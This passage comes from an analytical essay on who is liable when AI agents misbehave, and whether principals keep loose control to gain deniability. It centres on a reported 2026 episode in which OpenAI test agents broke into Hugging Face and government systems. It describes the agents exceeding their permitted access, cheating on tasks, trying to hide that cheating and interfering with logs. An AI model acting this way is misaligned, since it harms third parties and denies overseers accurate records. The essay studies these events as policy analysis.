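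| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs a system that agents had damaged, then resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to Hugging Face and says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| 23 September | Australia's prime minister reveals the June intrusion |

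OpenAI says that the agents' actions were unintended and that "no human directed" them. The company's training had rewarded some earlier cheating, and the agents seldom gave up on a task even when it seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

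### What OpenAI stood to gain and what it knew

Unlike the insurer, OpenAI gained little from its agents' misconduct. The intrusion did not raise their scores. Even if it had, OpenAI was running the test to decide which safeguards the model needed, so it would not have wanted the model to steal the answers. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. At the end of August, the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

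In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed to a different benefit, publicity, calling the July disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company whose models have just broken into another firm does show that they are capable. But a company can benefit from an accident without having wanted one, and the publicity soon included lawsuits and Senate hearings.

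OpenAI more plausibly gained time from loose control itself. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation based on internal emails and interviews. Two employees had told executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra precautions followed.

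If this account is right, executives knew of the weakness and left it in place. They also had a remedy in software that OpenAI already used to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI ran it on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

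By July the misconduct was also easier to foresee than in May. After the June alert, OpenAI's responders had traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal system as a message board and as a route into the network. But the company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. Different people in a company can each see only some of the warning signs, so it is hard to say what OpenAI as a whole knew when it restarted the tests.

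It is reasonable to argue that OpenAI could foresee some kind of escape and could reasonably have prevented it, but left it possible. But the motive in the reported emails is haste. An executive who wants to release a product on time has a reason to skip monitoring, even if others could trace the consequences. Skipping it out of haste could make the company negligent or reckless, depending on how well the executives understood the danger, but it is not evidence that they wanted deniability.

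The gaps in monitoring support the same conclusion. The insurer kept no record of lies that earned it money, whereas OpenAI did not monitor a test in which cheating harmed OpenAI.

### What the records can settle

OpenAI kept a great deal of evidence, including the agents' written reasoning, and let outsiders examine some of it. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, say they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing from their report that was important to their conclusions.

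The investigators say they examined the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw the agents breaking the rules. The investigators also studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, not why executives had supervised them so lightly. Their work can help show that the agents planned the intrusion, but the emails the New York Times saw bear more directly on the executives' motives.

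According to Painter, the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating and attempted to interfere with logs. An investigator who finds a gap in an AI agent's logs therefore has to consider whether the agent made it, as well as whether the principal was careless or wanted to conceal something. A dishonest principal could also falsely claim that the agent made the gap.

OpenAI's first disclosure is evidence against a plan to escape attribution. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and announced it the next day. A principal relying on deniability would have been tempted to say nothing, though not overwhelmingly, because Hugging Face might eventually have traced the agents and silence would then have looked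 much worse.

OpenAI was slower to disclose other incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal run by Services Australia, an Australian government agency. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines. The agent did not reach anyone's medical records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government learned of the breach almost three months later.

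Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted it should have told the government promptly after discovering the breaches. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 2 October that agents had got into another Australian agency.

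Agents had also accessed US government websites. OpenAI told the New York Times that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, and that its models often used government websites as authoritative sources. This explanation is believable at least for the Australian portal, because OpenAI had little to gain from breaking into a government computer for figures on medicine spending.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another incident, in which outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, much as investigators of the Iran-Contra affair recovered deleted messages from White House backup tapes. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed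 the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour in future.

These delays could reflect a slow review of an enormous number of actions, a wish to avoid embarrassment, or both. Embarrassment would be a reason to conceal an incident after it happened, but it would not show that OpenAI had supervised its agents loosely beforehand so that it could deny what they did.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

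On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the intrusion. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and is "responsible for the conduct of its agents". It wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and does not ask for damages.

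Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST also lists other incidents, including a May attack on the software distribution service RubyGems, and argues that OpenAI's agents will probably escape again unless the court steps in.

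LASST cites a California law that took effect in January 2026 to block the most obvious defence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law as barring a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". In a brief reply, OpenAI said that the incident was serious and that it had acted on it, but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". It did not blame the agents, so LASST is anticipating an argument that OpenAI may or may not make in court.

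According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. The June alert gives this some support. But OpenAI could have known this without wanting it to happen, and LASST can win without showing that OpenAI hoped to benefit from an excuse. The case could still produce evidence of motive if it goes far enough for the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages.

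### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports and politicians often describe OpenAI's agents as having gone "rogue". The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs used the word in the title of its 30 September hearing, *Rogue AI* (2026). Critics object that the word makes the agents sound like independent wrongdoers and so helps the company that ran them. The bank-hacking experiment by Carro and Lagnado gives this concern some support, since participants blamed a user less when the AI had chosen the method.

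At an event on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, described humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story".

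The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. It reportedly covers their safety controls for agents, their handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents got out of test environments. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency plans to seek testimony from executives. Sworn testimony could help establish motive, as it did when senators questioned CIA officials in 1975, though an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

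Ferguson had earlier opposed FTC action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought the agency should not punish a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI ran these agents itself.

The comparison with a tool fits the agents' actions less well, because OpenAI had told them to break into test software and they broke into a real company instead. They were more like a demolition firm's machine that knocks down the house next door. The firm could not expect the neighbours to blame the machine, but the neighbours would be wrong to conclude that the firm had wanted their house destroyed.

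Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested at the Senate hearing that people take the reports on the OpenAI incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). He said the result would read like a criminal indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt".

The agents' written reasoning shows why. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Similar notes in an employee's diary would help a prosecutor. Ohm's substitution also shows that the phrase "no human directed" explains little. An employer who said that no manager had directed hundreds of employees to break into another company would still face questions about who had hired, trained and supervised them.

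But the substitution also assumes that a sentence in an AI agent's reasoning can count as someone's knowledge, which is unsettled. The law recognises an employee's knowledge and intentions, and can sometimes treat them as the company's own. Ohm recognises this problem, and the same testimony discussed how poorly hacking laws that require intent fit AI agents. An indictment based on the rewritten reports would also mainly accuse the employees, leaving open whether their managers had been unlucky, careless or calculating.

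Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, goes further than Ferguson or Ohm. He argues that the agents did not go rogue because they broke no restriction, and that OpenAI's failure to forbid hacking suggests it wanted to see whether they would hack. The first claim is too broad, because OpenAI says that it had cut off internet access in many of the environments and that the agents found ways around this. In at least one training run in May, however, the company had allowed internet access, and an agent used somebody else's exposed login details to look for a missing file.

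The second claim infers, from the lack of a prohibition, that the team wanted to see agents hack real websites. But a team might also leave out a prohibition because it never imagined that agents would do this.

The contrary view is that nobody wanted these failures. Johnson writes that no human at OpenAI, Anthropic or any other leading AI company directed or asked agents to attack anyone, or even suggested it. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can cope with many ordinary mistakes by AI agents, and that the harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. The case against OpenAI, as Constantin and Law360 describe it, also rests on missing safeguards rather than an order.

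On the evidence so far, this view is probably right about OpenAI. But the lack of an order does not clear a principal, since the fourth insurer gave no order either. Better reasons to believe OpenAI are that it had little to gain from the intrusion, kept extensive records and identified itself.

These reasons may not excuse it next time. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known it was possible. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests and broken into other organisations by early August. By then every major developer had good reason to expect more escapes.

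By the earlier Bayesian reasoning, though, an incident is weaker evidence of a scheme when accidents are common across the industry. As incidents accumulate, the case that a company was reckless therefore strengthens much faster than the case that it acted strategically.

OpenAI mostly uses the word "misaligned". It explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This explanation shifts little blame away from OpenAI, which trained the models, supervised them and wrote the test, because every cause it identifies is something the company did. A business that had only rented the model could shift more blame with the same word, since it could point to the developer.

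### State hackers and the claim of accident

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said it had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

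The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm carrying out legitimate tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it, and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. It disputed the link between the hackers and the state, as governments did long before AI agents existed, and did not say that an AI agent had malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions. Anthropic had unusually good access to the records but published little technical evidence that outsiders could check, so the link to China is an allegation.

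If Anthropic is right, the hackers intended the attacks, and whoever received the stolen information gained from them. But the hackers did not control the software loosely, since people approved each important step. This was a covert operation like the U-2 flights, in which software did most of the work. Using Claude may have made the operation easier to trace, because it left records with an American company that had reason to study them. A state that cared most about deniability would probably run a freely available model on its own computers.

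A government may soon have an official way to claim that its agent acted by accident. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported. A prompt explanation through such a channel could prevent retaliation for an accident. In one of the OpenAI incidents, the company's agent got into an Australian government system while researching medicine spending. If it had entered a Chinese government system instead, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency.

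But a state that had sent an agent to steal secrets could give the same explanation. This possibility follows from the models of deniability, and neither government is known to have done this. Real accidents would make the lie easier to believe. Before 2026, a claim that hundreds of AI agents had broken into a foreign company on their own initiative would have sounded absurd.

Unlike China's denial in 2025, claiming an accident also means admitting that the agent belonged to the state. A state would probably do this only if it expected the victim to trace the attack anyway. In the payoff model, the state stops contesting a2 and tries to reduce the sanction, S. It would also be admitting that it could not control a dangerous system, an admission that Eisenhower avoided over the U-2 flights. Other governments might then demand compensation, a shutdown or access to the logs.

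The victim could judge a claim that the attack was an accident partly by when it was made. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role before Hugging Face had worked out who was responsible, which made its explanation more credible. A state that reported an accident only after the victim had traced the attack would deserve more suspicion. The victim could also look at what the agent took. If an agent supposedly collecting public statistics had copied only the plans for a submarine, an accident would be unlikely.

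Logs would be better evidence, but an honest government might refuse to share them because they would reveal how its systems work. Its refusal would look the same as a dishonest government's. The injured government might also accept a doubtful story to avoid escalating, as rival states sometimes did during the Cold War. That could prevent a crisis, but the other side would learn that the excuse had worked.

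## Laws that remove the excuse or make it costly

People harmed by a company's AI agent can usually sue, whereas a government that suspects another of lying about an accident seldom can. Lawmakers decide which excuses the court will accept. US politicians are arguing about this because the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether US law covers agents that misbehave without orders.

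The insurance director has more than one excuse, and each kind of law defeats a different one.

| What the law does | Excuse it defeats | Excuse it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Bars the defence that the AI acted alone | "The agent did it, not us" | "Nobody could have foreseen it" |
| Lowers the mental element | "We never intended it" | "We took reasonable care" |
| Imposes strict liability | "We were careful" | "Nobody can show that our agent did it" |
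| Names a responsible party in advance | "That was somebody else's job" | "I took reasonable steps" |

### Barring the defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, which LASST cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI, bars the simplest excuse. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to civil claims by someone who suffered harm, not to prosecutions.

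California legislated against the defence although its Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), had found no defendant who had used it successfully. The committee's only example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would read the draft as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final law expressly lets defendants raise all three.

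Suppose the customers sue the insurer in California over the flood cover. The director can't argue in defence that the agent invented it on its own. Her lawyers can still call an engineer to testify that nobody who had tested the agent would have expected it to lie. That testimony would describe the same autonomous behaviour, but as evidence about whether the lie was foreseeable.

That is still an improvement for the customers. If autonomy were a complete defence, it would end the case whatever the director had known. The customers can contest foreseeability using earlier complaints, test results and similar failures at other firms.

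The insurer could also argue that the customers would have bought the policies anyway, or that the model's developer was at fault. Blaming the developer may not help much against a claim for financial loss, because in California a victim can generally collect the full loss from any one of the defendants who jointly caused it.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. In the payoff model, AB 316 therefore probably raises a2, the chance of attribution under loose control, modestly. If it doubled a2 from 0.1 to 0.2, the director's payoff from loose control would still be 0.8.

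LASST faces another difficulty because California's computer crime law covers people who act "knowingly", and AB 316 does not settle whose knowledge counts when an AI agent breaks in.

### Intent in hacking law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), has the same problem. Congress passed it in 1986 with human intruders in mind. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes its main offences as intentionally entering a computer without authorisation, doing so with intent to defraud, and knowingly sending out code in order to cause damage. No court has decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system.

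Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current CFAA to bring charges over such incidents. Under the department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only days after it happened.

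A principal who wants deniability could exploit this. For example, a retailer's managers could tell its agent to find out what a rival will charge next month and set no limits, knowing that agents given such tasks sometimes break into computers. If the agent steals the price list, the retailer gets what it wanted, but no manager chose the computer, the method or the time.

Cohen and colleagues think the CFAA's existing recklessness provision might cover such conduct. It applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that a company could be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards, directs the model to exploit software weaknesses and leaves it a route to the internet.

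This argument has a gap. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, and the retailer would deny that it was.

The precedents they cite have the same limit. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. Appeal judges upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to do damage. But he had written the program to get into computers he had no right to enter. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a claim proceed against Porsche, which had deliberately sent a software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car. Both defendants intended the access, even though they did not expect the damage, whereas the retailer could say it intended neither.

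Victims who sue under the CFAA face the same problem, because they must show a violation of the act. The act also excludes claims for negligent design of software. The law professor Paul Ohm suggested a new right to sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, as Cohen and colleagues note. The order may lead to more investigations, but a president can't change the mental element that Congress put in the law.

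### Ignorance that counts as knowledge

American courts have a way to deal with people who arrange not to know something. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court considered the case of Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company that had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but did not mention the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and approved the design. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it had not known about the patent.

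The Supreme Court treated Pentalpha as if it had known. It held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court rejected the lower court's test, deliberate indifference to a known risk, as too weak. It took the doctrine of wilful blindness from criminal law, although the dispute was civil.

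The director who told staff to stop forwarding complaints probably meets both conditions, since she suspected the lies and acted to avoid confirming them. The director who chose the one-week deletion period would also meet them if someone could prove why she chose it. A director whose software kept no records by default has a much better defence, because she took no deliberate step.

If managers behave like the dictators in Grossman's experiments, who often stayed ignorant by default but seldom chose to, the doctrine covers only the rarer kind of wilful ignorance. Legislators could change that by requiring companies to keep records, so that anyone without them must have switched off the record-keeping or broken the rule.

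The requirement of a high probability is also hard to apply, because the probability depends on how many conversations are counted. An agent that lies in three conversations out of ten will probably not lie in any particular one, but it is almost certain to lie to at least one of several hundred customers. A prosecutor would want to ask what the director believed about the whole sales campaign, while her lawyers would want to ask what she believed about one customer.

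Wilful blindness can also substitute only for knowledge, not for intent, so it may not satisfy the CFAA's requirement of intentional access. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju's argument that companies can no longer plead ignorance after repeated incidents has the same weakness, because a company can know that its agents are capable of hacking without intending them to hack anyone.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

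Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA itself. A press release from Hawley's office, republished by Targeted News Service, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a news report from Taiwan, the bill contains separate tests for the two kinds of defendant:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
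- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to install reasonable safeguards.

Both would face civil and criminal liability. State attorneys general and the federal government could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

Hawley has described the bill a little differently. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports him saying it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The difference matters a great deal for the retailer. If operators are liable only for what they know, managers who have avoided learning what their agent does keep most of their excuse. Under a recklessness standard, a prosecutor would need to show only that the managers were aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason.

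According to 葉, the bill would also be harder on developers than on operators, because a developer is held responsible for what it should have known. This is odd when the operator chose the vague instruction and gained from the crime.

In early October, it was unclear whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, but a day later LaCasse was still describing plans to introduce it. Either way, it was not yet law.

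Developers can fairly object that such laws hold them responsible for their users' choices. Most leading models can hack, so a developer could rarely say it had no reason to know, and the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. As 葉 points out, people can run open-weight models on their own hardware and remove the safety limits. It would be hard to justify punishing the developer if someone did that and then ordered an attack.

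The objection is weaker when the user removes nothing and just gives the agent a goal. A developer can test what its model does when told only to find a rival's prices, and is better placed to run that test than most of its customers are.

Concentrating on developers carries a different risk. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. If suing the developer becomes much easier than suing the operator, victims will sue the developer, and an operator that deliberately kept control loose may never have to explain itself. Lawmakers can limit this risk by letting victims sue both companies and leaving the companies to argue over their shares of the liability.

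Several senators worry more about innovation. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to keep up with China, and Gary Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place", according to Liu. Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

A recklessness test should deter few useful products, because a company can avoid liability by taking seriously the dangers it knows about. The argument that liability discourages innovation is stronger against the words "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards". A small developer can't be sure what a jury will think reasonable, so it may hold back a product that was safe enough.

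### Liability without proof of fault

Strict liability makes the principal liable regardless of what they knew or intended. Liu reports that Ohm urged senators to consider it for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Hawley summarised the general idea as "if you break it, you pay for it". Under Ohm's version, the flood-policy customers would still have to prove fault, since they lost only money. So would Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post.

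In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a law that depends on intent could leave harm by software unpunished. A company could then reduce its legal exposure by replacing an employee with a program. They propose judging conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people and companies who deploy the software responsible. If the standard is negligence, a company that had taken proper care might still owe nothing.

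Ordinary employment law may not fill the gap. It makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if the employer was not at fault. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, a wrong for which a victim can sue. Software that owes nobody a legal duty can't breach one, so the insurer might argue that its agent committed no tort and that it therefore isn't liable. LawAI proposes giving AI agents legal duties. A strict liability law can avoid the problem more directly by requiring proof only that the company's agent caused the harm.

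The European Union is about to apply strict liability to AI, though mainly to the companies that make it. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data will not have to prove carelessness, but they must still show that a defect in the product caused the harm.

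The directive deals well with missing evidence. Once a victim has a plausible case, a judge can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the judge must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can still try to rebut that presumption.

The directive would do little about the insurer, however. Liability falls on the manufacturer and certain others in the supply chain, and a business that runs an agent with a vague goal is usually neither, though it could legally become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the software. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, like those of the flood-policy customers. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI.

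Many people think it unfair to make a company pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Matthias's lift manufacturer had done nothing wrong. Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although national governments may remove that defence.

Strict liability can make a company pay without accusing it of wrongdoing. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the company chose to run the agent, profited from it and could have insured against its errors. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) also argues that under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit how much of the dangerous activity it does.

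These arguments support making the company pay compensation but not sending its managers to prison. They are also a reason to be cautious about exempting unforeseeable harm, because a strategic principal will always say the harm was unforeseeable, and an honest one often will too.

### How strict liability changes the payoffs

Under strict liability, the insurance director is liable whether she ordered the lies or merely left them possible, so both attribution probabilities, a1 and a2, become 1. With the other numbers unchanged, she now loses 10 if she orders the lies and 4 if she keeps only loose control, so her best choice is to prevent them.

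But a claimant must still discover the lie and show that the insurer's agent told it. If the insurer keeps no records, the chance of detection, d, might fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The director then earns 5 by ordering the lies and 0.5 by leaving them possible.

| Rule | Records | Chance of detection | Ordering | Loose control | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | As in the base case | 0.4 | −8 | 1.4 | Loose control |
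| Strict liability | Kept | 0.4 | −10 | −4 | Prevention |
| Strict liability | None | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | Ordering |
| Strict liability, with a penalty of 6 for missing records | None | 0.1 | −1 | −5.5 | Prevention |

Under strict liability, the director gains nothing by being able to say that she never gave the order. She gains instead by concealing the lies, and she gains most if she orders them outright. Customers may be worse off than they were before strict liability, because an agent ordered to lie does so every time rather than three times in ten.

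If a penalty for missing records is certain and exceeds 5, it restores her reason to prevent the lies. If a regulator checked only half of all firms, the penalty would have to exceed 10. Doubling the sanction for the lies to just over 100 would also work, but a penalty for missing records can be much smaller because nobody has to find a lie first.

Existing rules on lost evidence are less dependable. A US federal judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company only if the company should have preserved them for a lawsuit and destroyed them to keep them from the other side. An insurer that deletes every email after a week, long before any customer complains, will usually escape this rule. The European presumption of a defect doesn't require bad intent, but it also applies only once somebody sues.

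Honest companies may also avoid looking for misconduct. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) explains why this can happen when companies are strictly liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring staff deters some crimes, but it also uncovers evidence of others that prosecutors can use against the company. If the second effect is larger, more liability can lead a company to monitor less.

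Suppose an honest insurer's agent makes 30 false statements a year. Each has a one in ten chance of coming to light and carries a sanction of 50 if it does, so the insurer can expect to pay 150 a year. If the insurer starts reviewing emails, the false statements fall to 15, but the chance that each comes to light rises to four in ten. The reviews halve the harm to customers, but the insurer can now expect to pay 300 in sanctions, plus the reviewers' wages.

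Arlen considers several remedies, including lower fines for companies that police themselves and limits on how prosecutors can use what a company finds. In this example, reviewing emails would reduce the insurer's bill only if the sanction fell below 25. A discount that large is dangerous if a strategic insurer can claim it too, because with a sanction of 25 and a detection rate of 0.4, the director who orders lies breaks even, and with any lower sanction she profits.

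A penalty for missing records avoids this difficulty because it punishes ignorance without making lying less risky. It can be unfair, since honest companies lose records too, and OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with their own records. Regulators could reasonably excuse a company that had kept copies where the agent couldn't reach them. Companies can also benefit from keeping records. Cohen and colleagues advise them to record the risks they considered before weakening any safeguard, because a documented analysis can help defend them against a charge of recklessness.

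These rules do little to deter a principal who can't pay. If the director's firm has only 20 to lose, a court can take no more than that, so under strict liability with full records, ordering the lies would earn 10 − 0.4 × 20, or 2. A large company could deliberately create this situation by running the agent through a subsidiary with almost no assets. The anonymous hobbyist who ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh may already have had little to lose.

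Compulsory insurance would at least compensate the victims. It could also improve supervision if insurers charged more for agents that nobody monitors, though they would need access to the records to identify those agents. Britain already relies on insurance for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays the victim of a crash that such a car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

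### Naming someone before the harm

Lawmakers can require somebody to accept responsibility beforehand, instead of waiting until after an accident to work out who should have been in control. Congress did this for covert action when it required presidents to sign a finding. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does it for self-driving cars.

Before the government authorises a car to drive itself, a company must take responsibility for how the car drives. This company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be of good repute and have enough money. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over if the car gives proper warning and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Where nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator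 must oversee the journey.

The act therefore takes away two of the company's excuses: that the car acted on its own, and that the human should have been watching. The second excuse puts people in a moral crumple zone. The company also commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so no one can yet say how well it works.

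A similar scheme for AI agents in general would be harder to run than one for cars, which have number plates and which few people build themselves. Anyone can download and start an AI agent without permission, and the people who most want deniability would be the least likely to register. The scheme is more practical in industries that already require a licence, such as insurance.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager did not order the breach.

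In Britain, then, the insurance director couldn't say the agent was the technology department's concern if her own statement covered sales. Saying she had never told it to lie wouldn't be enough either. She would have to argue that setting only a sales target and leaving the emails unread was reasonable supervision.

The director would have an important advantage because the regulator has to prove its case. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that rule in 2016 before it took effect. Missing records may therefore help her, whereas they would have hurt her under the original rule.

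The evidence that the regime changed conduct is encouraging but weak. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, reported that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and any real improvement might have come from other reforms since the 2008 financial crisis, such as tighter rules on bonuses.

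Regulators have punished few senior managers for poor supervision. The case most similar to one involving an AI agent is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, relying heavily on an outside supplier, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. The regulator did not have to show that he wanted the system to fail or expected to benefit from blaming the supplier.

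Naming individuals also gives companies a reason to choose someone expendable. An insurer could make a junior compliance officer responsible for its AI agent while the sales director kept setting the agent's targets. The British regime limits this by attaching responsibility to senior posts and requiring approval for the people who hold them. A law that let companies name anyone would allow them to shift blame onto employees with little control over the agent.

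## Instructions, records and agent designs that expose the principal

A British regulator can punish the insurance director only by proving that she supervised her agent unreasonably, but she decides what the agent records. Other liability rules have a similar weakness, because a principal who wants deniability will avoid creating the evidence these rules depend on. Designers can build agents that produce this evidence from the start, and lawmakers can require them to.

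### Making the principal choose

At present the director can type "hit the quarterly target" and press start. An explicit-instruction interface would first ask how the agent may describe cover to customers, and would offer named options:

- only in wording that the compliance department has approved
- in its own words, with a person checking one email in twenty
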